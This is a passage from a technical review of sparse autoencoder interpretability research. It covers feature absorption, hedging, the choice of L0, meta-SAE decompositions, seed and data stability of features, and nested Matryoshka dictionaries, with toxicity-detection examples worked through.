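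These rates probably underestimate absorption. They leave out partial absorption, where the main feature still fires weakly, and tokens where two features share the parent's direction between them. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating features at the original word has little effect. Absorption may well continue in those layers, but this method can't detect it.

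The problem may also be smaller than reported. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and gave no estimate of false positives. Spelling may also be an unusually bad case, because every word falls under the broad concept of its first letter and wide dictionaries have many features for single words.

Chanin and colleagues offer absorption as only a partial explanation of why SAE features fire on fewer cases of a concept than expected.

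### Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem

Using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption can create another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated underlying features together. This mixing, called hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty.

Take the toy example again, with toxicity in 25% of inputs and insult in 5%, always with toxicity, but give the SAE only one feature. The clean choice is to point it along the toxicity direction, t, and ignore insults. Every toxic insult then leaves an error of 1, which averages 0.05 over all inputs. Tilting the feature slightly towards the insult direction, i, does better. Without a bias or a sparsity penalty, the best direction is proportional to

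t + 0.24 i

and the average error falls to 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on data with these probabilities and found nearly the same mixture, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

A hedged toxicity feature fires more strongly on insults than on other toxic comments, by about 24% in this example, whereas an absorbed one doesn't fire on insults at all. Their weights also differ. Hedging adds the child's direction to both the encoder and the decoder of the parent's feature, while absorption subtracts it from the encoder and leaves the decoder unchanged.

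Hedging can also occur between properties that aren't strictly parent and child. If two properties tend to occur together, a feature for one picks up a little of the other, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend to occur apart, the feature picks up a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. A toxicity feature in a small dictionary might therefore contain a negative amount of politeness, which would make it respond less to "Thank you for being such an idiot."

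To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with that of a copy trained further without the new features. If the old features had been free of hedging, adding new ones should have made no difference. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as width increased but stayed above zero at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

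In one case, the single feature added to a dictionary of 8,192 fired on references to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages mainly use to link to CSS files. The "rel" feature had already partly represented CSS before the new feature was added.

### The wrong number of active features

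Even a dictionary of the right width can learn the wrong features if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data from 50 correlated underlying features, of which an average of 11 were present at once. An SAE with 50 features and an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed up others. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was a mixture of underlying features.

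The reason is again reconstruction error. If only five features can fire on an input with eleven properties, the error is lower when each feature also carries a little of the properties that usually accompany its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a dictionary with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned mixtures. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

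Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, or whether a single right value exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a rough guide. Features that partly contain each other should point in more similar directions, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with 32,768 features, the average began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks also performed best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

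In the first-letter study, the best average F1 scores came from SAEs with a lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, and both advise against inferring a precise optimum from their results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. It is therefore better to treat 200 as a reason for caution about very sparse SAEs than as a target.

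In the first-letter study, features in SAEs with a low L0 missed many cases but rarely fired on the wrong letter. Features in SAEs with a high L0 caught more cases, but they also fired on other letters.

Mixed features are also a problem for steering. Adding a feature that contains parts of several correlated properties pushes the model towards all of them at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

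### Absorption as a form of splitting

Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does. This lets him describe absorption as ordinary splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The dictionary has one feature for labradors and another for all other dogs, instead of one for each breed.

In the earlier example of ten invented sentences, sentences 1 to 7 were toxic, and 1, 2 and 7 were insults. If an insult feature absorbs the insults, the old toxicity feature fires only on sentences 3 to 6. Together the two features cover every toxic sentence without overlap, so they fully meet the definition of splitting. The only difference from a harmless split is that an analyst who looks at the feature for sentences 3 to 6 will probably still call it "toxicity".

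Dorrell also shows that a dictionary can safely leave out a property that varies freely while the dictionary's existing features are off. But if it has a feature for "dog" and none for "labrador", the best "dog" feature must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is the hedging that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observed. For a strict parent and child in Dorrell's idealised dictionary, the parent's feature therefore includes some of the child's direction if the child has no feature, and can't keep covering the child's cases once the child has its own.

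### A different meaning of "absorption"

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean nearly the opposite. There, the child features disappear and a single parent feature represents them all, as when one "fruit" feature replaces those for apples, bananas and pears. The paper derives a formula for when the savings from this outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose each child that is present adds a shared parent direction of length one, plus a part of its own of length α, with all these directions perpendicular. The SAE pays λ for every active feature, whatever its strength. If k children are present, it can represent them in two ways:

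- With one feature per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λk.
- With only the parent feature, the cost is λ plus an error of α²k, because the children's own parts are missing.

The parent feature is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. When only one child is present, the parent feature never gives a lower loss, because one feature fires either way and the parent leaves an error. Under this model, comments that contain only an insult or only a threat would never favor a collapse into a general toxicity feature, but comments that mix several kinds of abuse could.

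The formula predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings where the researchers compared the losses directly, though this mostly checks the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs on such data, the changeover came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings, where steps are changes in the number of features allowed to fire.

The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and how often a family's members shared the same top feature, but the correlation was +0.41. They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children, and fixed it before testing it on new families of words. The correlations were then in the predicted direction, at −0.605 in one layer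 and −0.914 in another. However, the measure differed between the two layers, and the formula used the total number of children in a family instead of the number present at once.

The paper states explicitly that its threshold doesn't predict whether a feature will fail to activate on some examples of its concept, so the threshold can't be used to estimate how often a toxicity feature will fail to activate on insults.

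### One feature as an alarm

Suppose a platform uses a single SAE feature to detect toxic comments, and the feature fires on 95% of them. If the misses were random, someone who posted three toxic comments would go undetected only about once in 8,000 times (0.05³). But if the missing 5% are the comments that contain one particular slur, because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word, then the detector misses every toxic comment with that slur, even though its overall sensitivity is still 95%.

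Slurs may be especially prone to this because text containing one is nearly always toxic, much as the word "short" always starts with S. Experiments on spelling can't show how large the gap is for toxicity, but the platform could look for it by measuring the broad feature's sensitivity separately for each common slur or threat. In the same test, partial absorption would appear as unusually weak firing, and a platform with a high alarm threshold would miss those cases completely.

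Turning off the broad feature could leave the concept in place wherever a narrower feature has absorbed it. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's spelling by switching off the main feature for a word's true first letter and turning on the one for another letter. The spelling changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, because a feature for the word itself would still contain the letter's direction. Similarly, ablating a toxicity feature wouldn't remove the toxicity direction from a feature for a slur.

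Absorbing features are hard to find. In the first-letter study, most had a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe. In 2,304 dimensions, about 130 out of 16,000 random directions would score above 0.05 by chance, so an investigator would have to ablate the candidates to find the absorbing ones. An investigator who only wanted to detect the broad concept could instead apply a linear probe to the whole activation. The S probe detected the first letter of "short" even though the main S feature did not fire, because absorption changes how the dictionary divides up an activation but leaves the activation itself unchanged.

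## Is there one complete and correct set of finer features?

An SAE's width, L0 and sparsity penalty all affect which features it learns. This would matter less if one dictionary were correct and the others approximated it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the features of a correct dictionary as canonical units. They would be atomic (not made up of simpler features), complete (together covering everything the model represents) and unique (no other set would do equally well). If toxicity had canonical parts, a moderator could list them, know that the list left nothing out, and expect another team studying the same model to produce the same list.

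Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find one complete and correct set of features. According to a theory from October 2026, they can, at least for common concepts, if the dictionary is wide enough and enough features are allowed to fire at once.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE, itself trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each decoder direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-features.

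Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list what it found in the feature that fires on references to Albert Einstein:

| Meta-feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

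The feature for rugby has parts for sports, leagues, Ireland and words that start with "R". The one for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These look more like lists of associations than definitions.

Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions with a matching test. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-features active on one feature and had it choose that feature's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would usually be enough. For example, "science, famous, German" is enough to pick Einstein over rugby and Android, even though it also describes Max Planck.

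Some evidence also suggests that the parts affect the model's output. In an informal case study of three cities, Bart and colleagues found a combination of meta-features that made GPT-2 favor French as the language of Tokyo and the euro as its currency, while still placing the city in Japan.

Many meta-features closely resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the nearest direction from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This suggests that the features in a large dictionary are partly combinations of the features in a small one, as the combination account of splitting predicts.

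For example, a dictionary of 24,576 features has one feature for the word "talk", with a single meta-feature for speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, this feature splits into seven. One, for "talk" as a noun, also has a meta-feature for verbs used as nouns, and another, for "Talk" at the start of a sentence, also has one for imperatives. However, Bart and colleagues trained this particular meta-SAE on eight dictionaries at once, so directions that already existed in the small dictionaries appeared several times in its training data. They suspect that this repetition is largely why the broad feature has only one meta-feature.

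### The other 45%

The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it matters a great deal what the other 45% contains. Take Einstein. If the six directions in the table were perpendicular, they would account for the sum of the squared strengths,

0.31² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.21² + 0.20² + 0.19² ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the direction's squared length. The real figure will differ, because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, but a large part of "Einstein" is probably none of these things.

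That remainder could be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-features for 49,152 directions, too few for each person to have one of their own, so anything specific to one feature would end up in the error. The remainder could also be further shared parts left out by the limit of about four, or noise from training the original SAE.

If the remainder is specific to Einstein, the model might instead have an underlying feature for Einstein that can't be broken down further, to which the SAE has added pieces of other features. Bart and colleagues point out that physics and Germany come up whenever Einstein does, so the sparsest code lets one feature supply all three, as in absorption. One could test this by subtracting the six parts, steering the model with what is left, and checking whether it still writes about Einstein.

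The experiment is good evidence that decoder directions aren't atomic, but much weaker evidence about the model's underlying features. Bart and colleagues don't claim to have found the true atoms. Their most common meta-feature, active on 2% of the features, has no clear meaning.

### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a method they call stitching, in which they add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction improves.

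If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the stitched SAE is representing the same thing twice. Suppose an activation contains an insult direction with strength 1, and the smaller SAE already supplies all of it. Adding a feature for "idiot" that supplies another 0.9 in the same direction raises the squared error from 0 to 0.81. Such a feature is a reconstruction feature, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

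Sorting features by cosine similarity avoided testing every combination, which would have taken too long. In GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its similarity to every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Two public SAEs on Gemma-2-2B required a lower threshold of 0.4.

The SAE with 1,536 features has 657 novel ones compared with the SAE with 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". No feature in the smaller SAE has a similarity much above 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE does worse on text where this feature fires than on other text, with a mean squared error of 3.29 instead of 2.70. In the larger SAE, the gap is about half as big (2.52 against 2.23).

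Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE cuts its error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The larger SAE's error is 2.22, so novel features account for roughly half of its advantage. The rest comes from swapping the reconstruction features, which also makes the code sparser. By adding and swapping features in turn, Leask and colleagues moved step by step from an SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288, and found novel features at each size. Some of the reconstruction features closely matched several features in the smaller SAE, so they looked more like mergers than splits.

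A smaller SAE therefore misses some features entirely and blurs some of those it has. But the threshold probably labels too many features as novel. A feature that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each, so it would count as novel even if the dictionary already had all three. A real example is the Einstein feature. Its closest match among 3,072 features has a similarity of only 0.39, so it counts as novel under the stitching rule, but the meta-SAE breaks it into parts that resemble features in that same dictionary. Both results can be right if the feature has a part of its own as well as the shared ones.

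### How much is left out?

None of this proves that a sufficiently large dictionary would still be incomplete. The errors of the eight GPT-2 SAEs, five of which appear below, give some idea of how far these SAEs are from being complete.

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered, zero baseline | Loss recovered, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
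| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times as wide removes 58% of the error. The first doubling removes 18%, partly because L0 is also higher, and the last removes only 6%. The cleanest comparison is between 3,072 and 49,152 features, where L0 is the same and the error falls by 36%.

The last two columns look much better. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

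loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L is the prediction loss, and "ablated" means zeros or average values replace the activations. Bricken and colleagues found that, in their one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. They warn against taking these figures at face value, and there are three reasons to think the percentage overstates how good the SAE is.

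The share of loss that an SAE recovers depends on how badly the model does without the layer. In an invented example, the loss is 3 normally and 13 when zeros replace the activations. An SAE that recovers 98% leaves the loss at 3.2, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. That is a substantial loss of ability, although 98% sounds nearly perfect. For the smallest GPT-2 dictionary, the unrecovered share rises from 8.5% to 12.4% when the baseline uses average activations instead of zeros, even though the SAE is the same.

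The percentage also depends mostly on what is common in the data. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features, with each additional percentage point requiring more features than the last. Adding a feature to the dictionary for a slur that appears once in a million tokens barely changes the average loss.

Finally, every feature counts towards the score, including those nobody understands. A stricter test would replace each feature's strength with the strength a language model predicts from the feature's description. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage, at 2023 prices.

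### What the error consists of

If the remaining error came only from features the SAE hasn't learned yet, more width would eventually remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for evidence of this in more than 300 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that the error follows a curve that levels off above zero as width grows.

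Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

h − ĥ ≈ Bh

The linear prediction worked surprisingly well, capturing between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. An SAE that fails to represent some large subspace would produce this pattern, because the missing part of each activation is a linear function of the activation. This linear part of the error shrank as SAEs got wider, as one would expect if wider SAEs were learning features that narrower ones missed.

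The other part, which no matrix could predict, instead stayed about the same size in the middle layers of both Gemma models as SAE width grew with L0 fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this nonlinear part, the reconstructions were worse and the features were less interpretable. Yet leaving it out hurt the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

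If the trend continues at larger widths, some of the error will never go away, but this is an extrapolation. Nobody has established what the nonlinear part of the error is. The encoder accounts for only a little of it, since a slower, more thorough search for the best feature strengths reduced it very slightly. Curved features, which an SAE may only tile approximately, could also contribute.

More speculatively, *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that the error contains information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. Adding a component for such interactions to an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B reduced the error by 23%. But an ordinary linear part of that component supplied 95.5% of the correction, so most of the improvement did not come from interactions.

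SAEs can also miss rare concepts. Engels and colleagues report that in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, whether an SAE had learned a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended predictably on how often that concept occurred. An SAE with a feature for a common slur may have too few features to include one for a slur a hundred times rarer.

### The same data and a different seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If the features were unique, the seed shouldn't matter.

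Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the features once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

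Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these "orphans" had low interpretability scores, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on bits of text inside longer words. A single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

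Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, extended this to 96 seeds on GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The published figures vary widely:

| Study | SAEs | Matching rule | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 features | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
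| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Nearest decoder direction | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, pairs of equal width | Nearest decoder direction | 94% |

Much of the spread comes from the type of SAE. The 94% is for SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the features in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 recurred in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64. But the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found that wider dictionaries overlap less, which counts against the idea that features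 converge as dictionaries grow.

Longer training makes features more consistent across runs, up to a point. The share of features that recur in at most 5% of runs fell early in training, then stayed at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

The average recurrence rate was 75%, but most features recurred either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). The stable features carried most of the information. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a set of them, the reconstruction and the model's predictions got much worse than when they switched off four times as many unstable ones. They switched off more unstable features because those fire less than half as often. The unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

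On a GPT-2 with random weights, SAE features could still get high automated interpretability scores for detection, but most of the features that recur across seeds disappeared. Recurrence is therefore useful evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, but not that the feature is atomic, since every run shares the same training objective.

### Can a group be stable when its members aren't?

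Two dictionaries can contain the same information and share no features. Suppose that one run learns three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These are also perpendicular and have length one. The highest similarity between a feature in one run and a feature in the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 nothing recurs. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and if strengths could be negative, either could rebuild any activation in it. (An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it would need a few extra directions.)

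Sparsity usually determines which of several equally accurate sets of directions a sparse autoencoder learns. If the underlying features are separate and rarely occur together, directions that line up with them give a sparser code than rotated ones. If the activations fill the space more evenly, as they might for a curved feature, the result may depend on the random seed. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that some curved features have no unique description as a finite set of directions, and that this might be why features keep splitting.

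Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The researchers used an artificial example to show how this could arise. It had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

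So a group of features can be stable when its members aren't, but the region they share can be large. The unstable features in GPT-2 occupy an effective 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, or between 450 and 500 of 768 (the figure for stable features is about 80%). A region that large could contain almost anything, so we learn little about what a feature means from knowing that it lies inside. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have shown one way instability can arise, but haven't proved that it explains every unstable feature.

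For toxicity, we would want the same result for a much smaller group of features. An investigator could take two SAEs trained with different seeds, collect the features in each that fire on insults, and compare the subspaces the two groups span, using random groups of equally common features as a baseline. If the subspaces matched, she could monitor the whole group even if a feature for "insults about intelligence" appeared in only one of the SAEs.

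### Different amounts and kinds of data

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on the least data had nearly the same reconstruction quality. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was only 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

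Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has settled on a particular set of features. The trend suggests that more data would raise the overlap, but the study doesn't compare two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens, so the highest possible overlap is unclear. The reported overlap may also be too high, because in two of the three example pairs listed, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be an unlikely coincidence unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

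Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained language models. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, lower than for the Arabic feature, and the median for neurons was 0.46. They suggest that the poorly matched features might come from different ways of splitting the same thing, or from real differences between the models.

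### The case for true features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most ambitious case for a correct dictionary. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms, and work out what follows.

Their first theorem is that, under certain conditions, the atoms are the only efficient description. No other dictionary can rebuild every activation perfectly with fewer than K features at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K at a time on some inputs.

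The theorem does not cover the colour-and-shape example, in which combinations such as "red triangle" halved the number of active features. It requires strengths to vary independently, whereas red and triangle always had strength 1 in that example. If their strengths did vary independently, the combinations would no longer work, because no single fixed direction can represent both a strongly red, faintly triangular input and a faintly red, strongly triangular one. The theorem also requires every possible set of K atoms to occur together in some input, which seems implausible for real text.

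A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. It guarantees that, with the right limit on active features, a dictionary of m features will recover any atom that is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. A growing dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms it has found and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of m, although simulations recovered many more.

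Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

- Features in small SAEs should persist. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072.
- SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the median was 1%.
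- Broad features that disappear as a dictionary grows should eventually come back.

The results for the letter "a" illustrate the third prediction. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature fired on at least 88% of the test cases for each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best general "a" feature fired on only 24 to 39% of the cases for "ab", "ap" and "as". With 131,072 features, that figure rose to more than 90%, and the dictionary also had separate features for the individual prefixes.

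However, the larger dictionaries could also use more features at once, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones the same limit, the dip disappeared. They accept that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting, which fits the earlier evidence that many SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

The 70% of the 4,096 features that persist amount to about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and they tend to be the most common ones. They could persist even if most of a wide dictionary depends on the seed. Across the two embedding models, 11,000 of the 131,072 features (about 8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7.

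### Which dictionary contains the atoms?

Leask and colleagues describe the "Einstein" feature in a large dictionary as a compound of simpler features that a small dictionary already has. Peng and colleagues describe nearly the opposite relationship, in which the small dictionary contains the compounds (which they call "molecules") and the large one separates them. One feature in their 4,096-feature dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which has its own feature in their 131,072-feature dictionary.

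The second picture is partly circular. Peng and colleagues use the features of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms when they break down the smaller ones, so their method will always make the largest dictionary look atomic.

The angles between features are better evidence, because compounds that share a part should point in similar directions. In the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features, "Einstein" has a similarity of 0.50 with "physics" and 0.47 with "Edison", so these features probably share parts. Among the features for prefixes starting with "a", the median similarity was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 and 0.01 in one of 131,072, which suggests that features in the larger dictionary no longer included the common part. Differences between the SAEs may therefore explain the disagreement. The GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 of about 43, while the largest SAEs for the embedding models could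 use 128 features on each text. Training a GPT-2 SAE with a much higher L0 and then running a meta-SAE on it would help settle this.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't give unique directions for a parent and its child, as Peng and colleagues show. Suppose that an activation contains toxicity, with strength x and direction t, and insult, with strength y and direction i. Then for any positive number c,

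xt + yi = (x + cy)t + y(i − ct)

On the right, the toxicity feature fires more strongly on insults, and the insult feature's direction contains less toxicity. Each feature still fires on exactly the same texts as on the left, and the reconstruction is identical. A monitor that only checks whether a feature fires would therefore give the same results. But steering the model by adding i − ct would push it towards insults and away from toxicity at the same time.

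The theory also assumes that there is no error, whereas Engels and colleagues found that part of the error didn't shrink with width. On curved features, Peng and colleagues reply that a few ordinary features can trace out a curve if their strengths are correlated, and they show this for dates and colours. This makes curves compatible with atoms but doesn't show that the atoms exist. As a next step, Peng and colleagues propose repeating the three tests on the residual stream of a language model, which would be more informative.

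### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

Others have given up on finding the one correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. When they used single features to predict labels in eight datasets, the best width depended on the dataset. Bart and colleagues compare this to the natural sciences, where cells are the right unit for some questions and organisms for others.

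The evidence on stability supports a position between the view that there is one correct set of features and the view that the features are arbitrary. A core of common features recurs across dictionary widths, seeds and datasets and accounts for most of the reconstruction, so these features don't seem arbitrary. The rarer features, which make up much of what a wide dictionary adds, are far less dependable, and these are the features that provide finer distinctions.

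However, a dictionary chosen for its usefulness may not include every feature in the model. Paulo and Belrose trace much of the early interest in SAEs to the hope of listing every feature, which might make it possible to verify that a model will never lie. An incomplete dictionary cannot support that guarantee. If one of its features fires on threats and affects the model's output, that is still good evidence that the model represents threats. But if an auditor searches the dictionary for threats and finds nothing, the model may still represent them, and a wider dictionary or one trained with another seed might have contained the missing feature.

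## Can one dictionary keep broad and narrow features together?

Someone who tries dictionaries of several widths and keeps the most useful one still has to accept its faults, such as hedging if it is narrow or absorption if it is wide. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to train a single dictionary that has both a toxicity feature that fires on all toxic text and narrower features for insults and threats. The proposed methods change the SAE's training objective or structure so that absorbing the broad feature no longer lowers the loss.

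### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes one with 65,536 features, in which the first 2,048 must also work as a dictionary by themselves. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. If ĥₘ is the reconstruction of an activation h from the first m features alone, the loss is

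‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖h − ĥ₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖h − ĥ₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖²

plus an auxiliary term that discourages features from going permanently silent. An ordinary SAE has only the last of the five reconstruction terms. The earliest features contribute to all five, so it pays for them to cover common, general properties, while later features can specialise.

The earlier toy example, with toxicity in 25% of inputs and insult in 5%, always with toxicity, shows why a parent feature can't stay off when a child in a later group fires. Suppose the SAE has two features, and the first, toxicity, must also reconstruct inputs by itself. Under absorption, the two features together still reconstruct every input perfectly, but the toxicity feature alone reconstructs nothing on an insult. The whole activation, t + i, is missing, so the squared error is 2. If the toxicity feature also fires on insults,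 only i is missing, and the squared error is 1.

| | Error of first feature alone | Error of both features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Separate toxicity and insult | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Slightly mixed toxicity feature | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The loss of an ordinary SAE includes only the reconstruction error from using both features together, so absorption gives a lower loss because it is sparser. In the nested version, absorption adds 0.05 to the loss, while the sparser code lowers the loss by only about 0.003 with an L1 penalty of weight 0.1.

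The last row of the table shows hedging. The total is lowest when the first feature points along t + 0.12i, which is about half as much mixing as in an SAE with only one feature.

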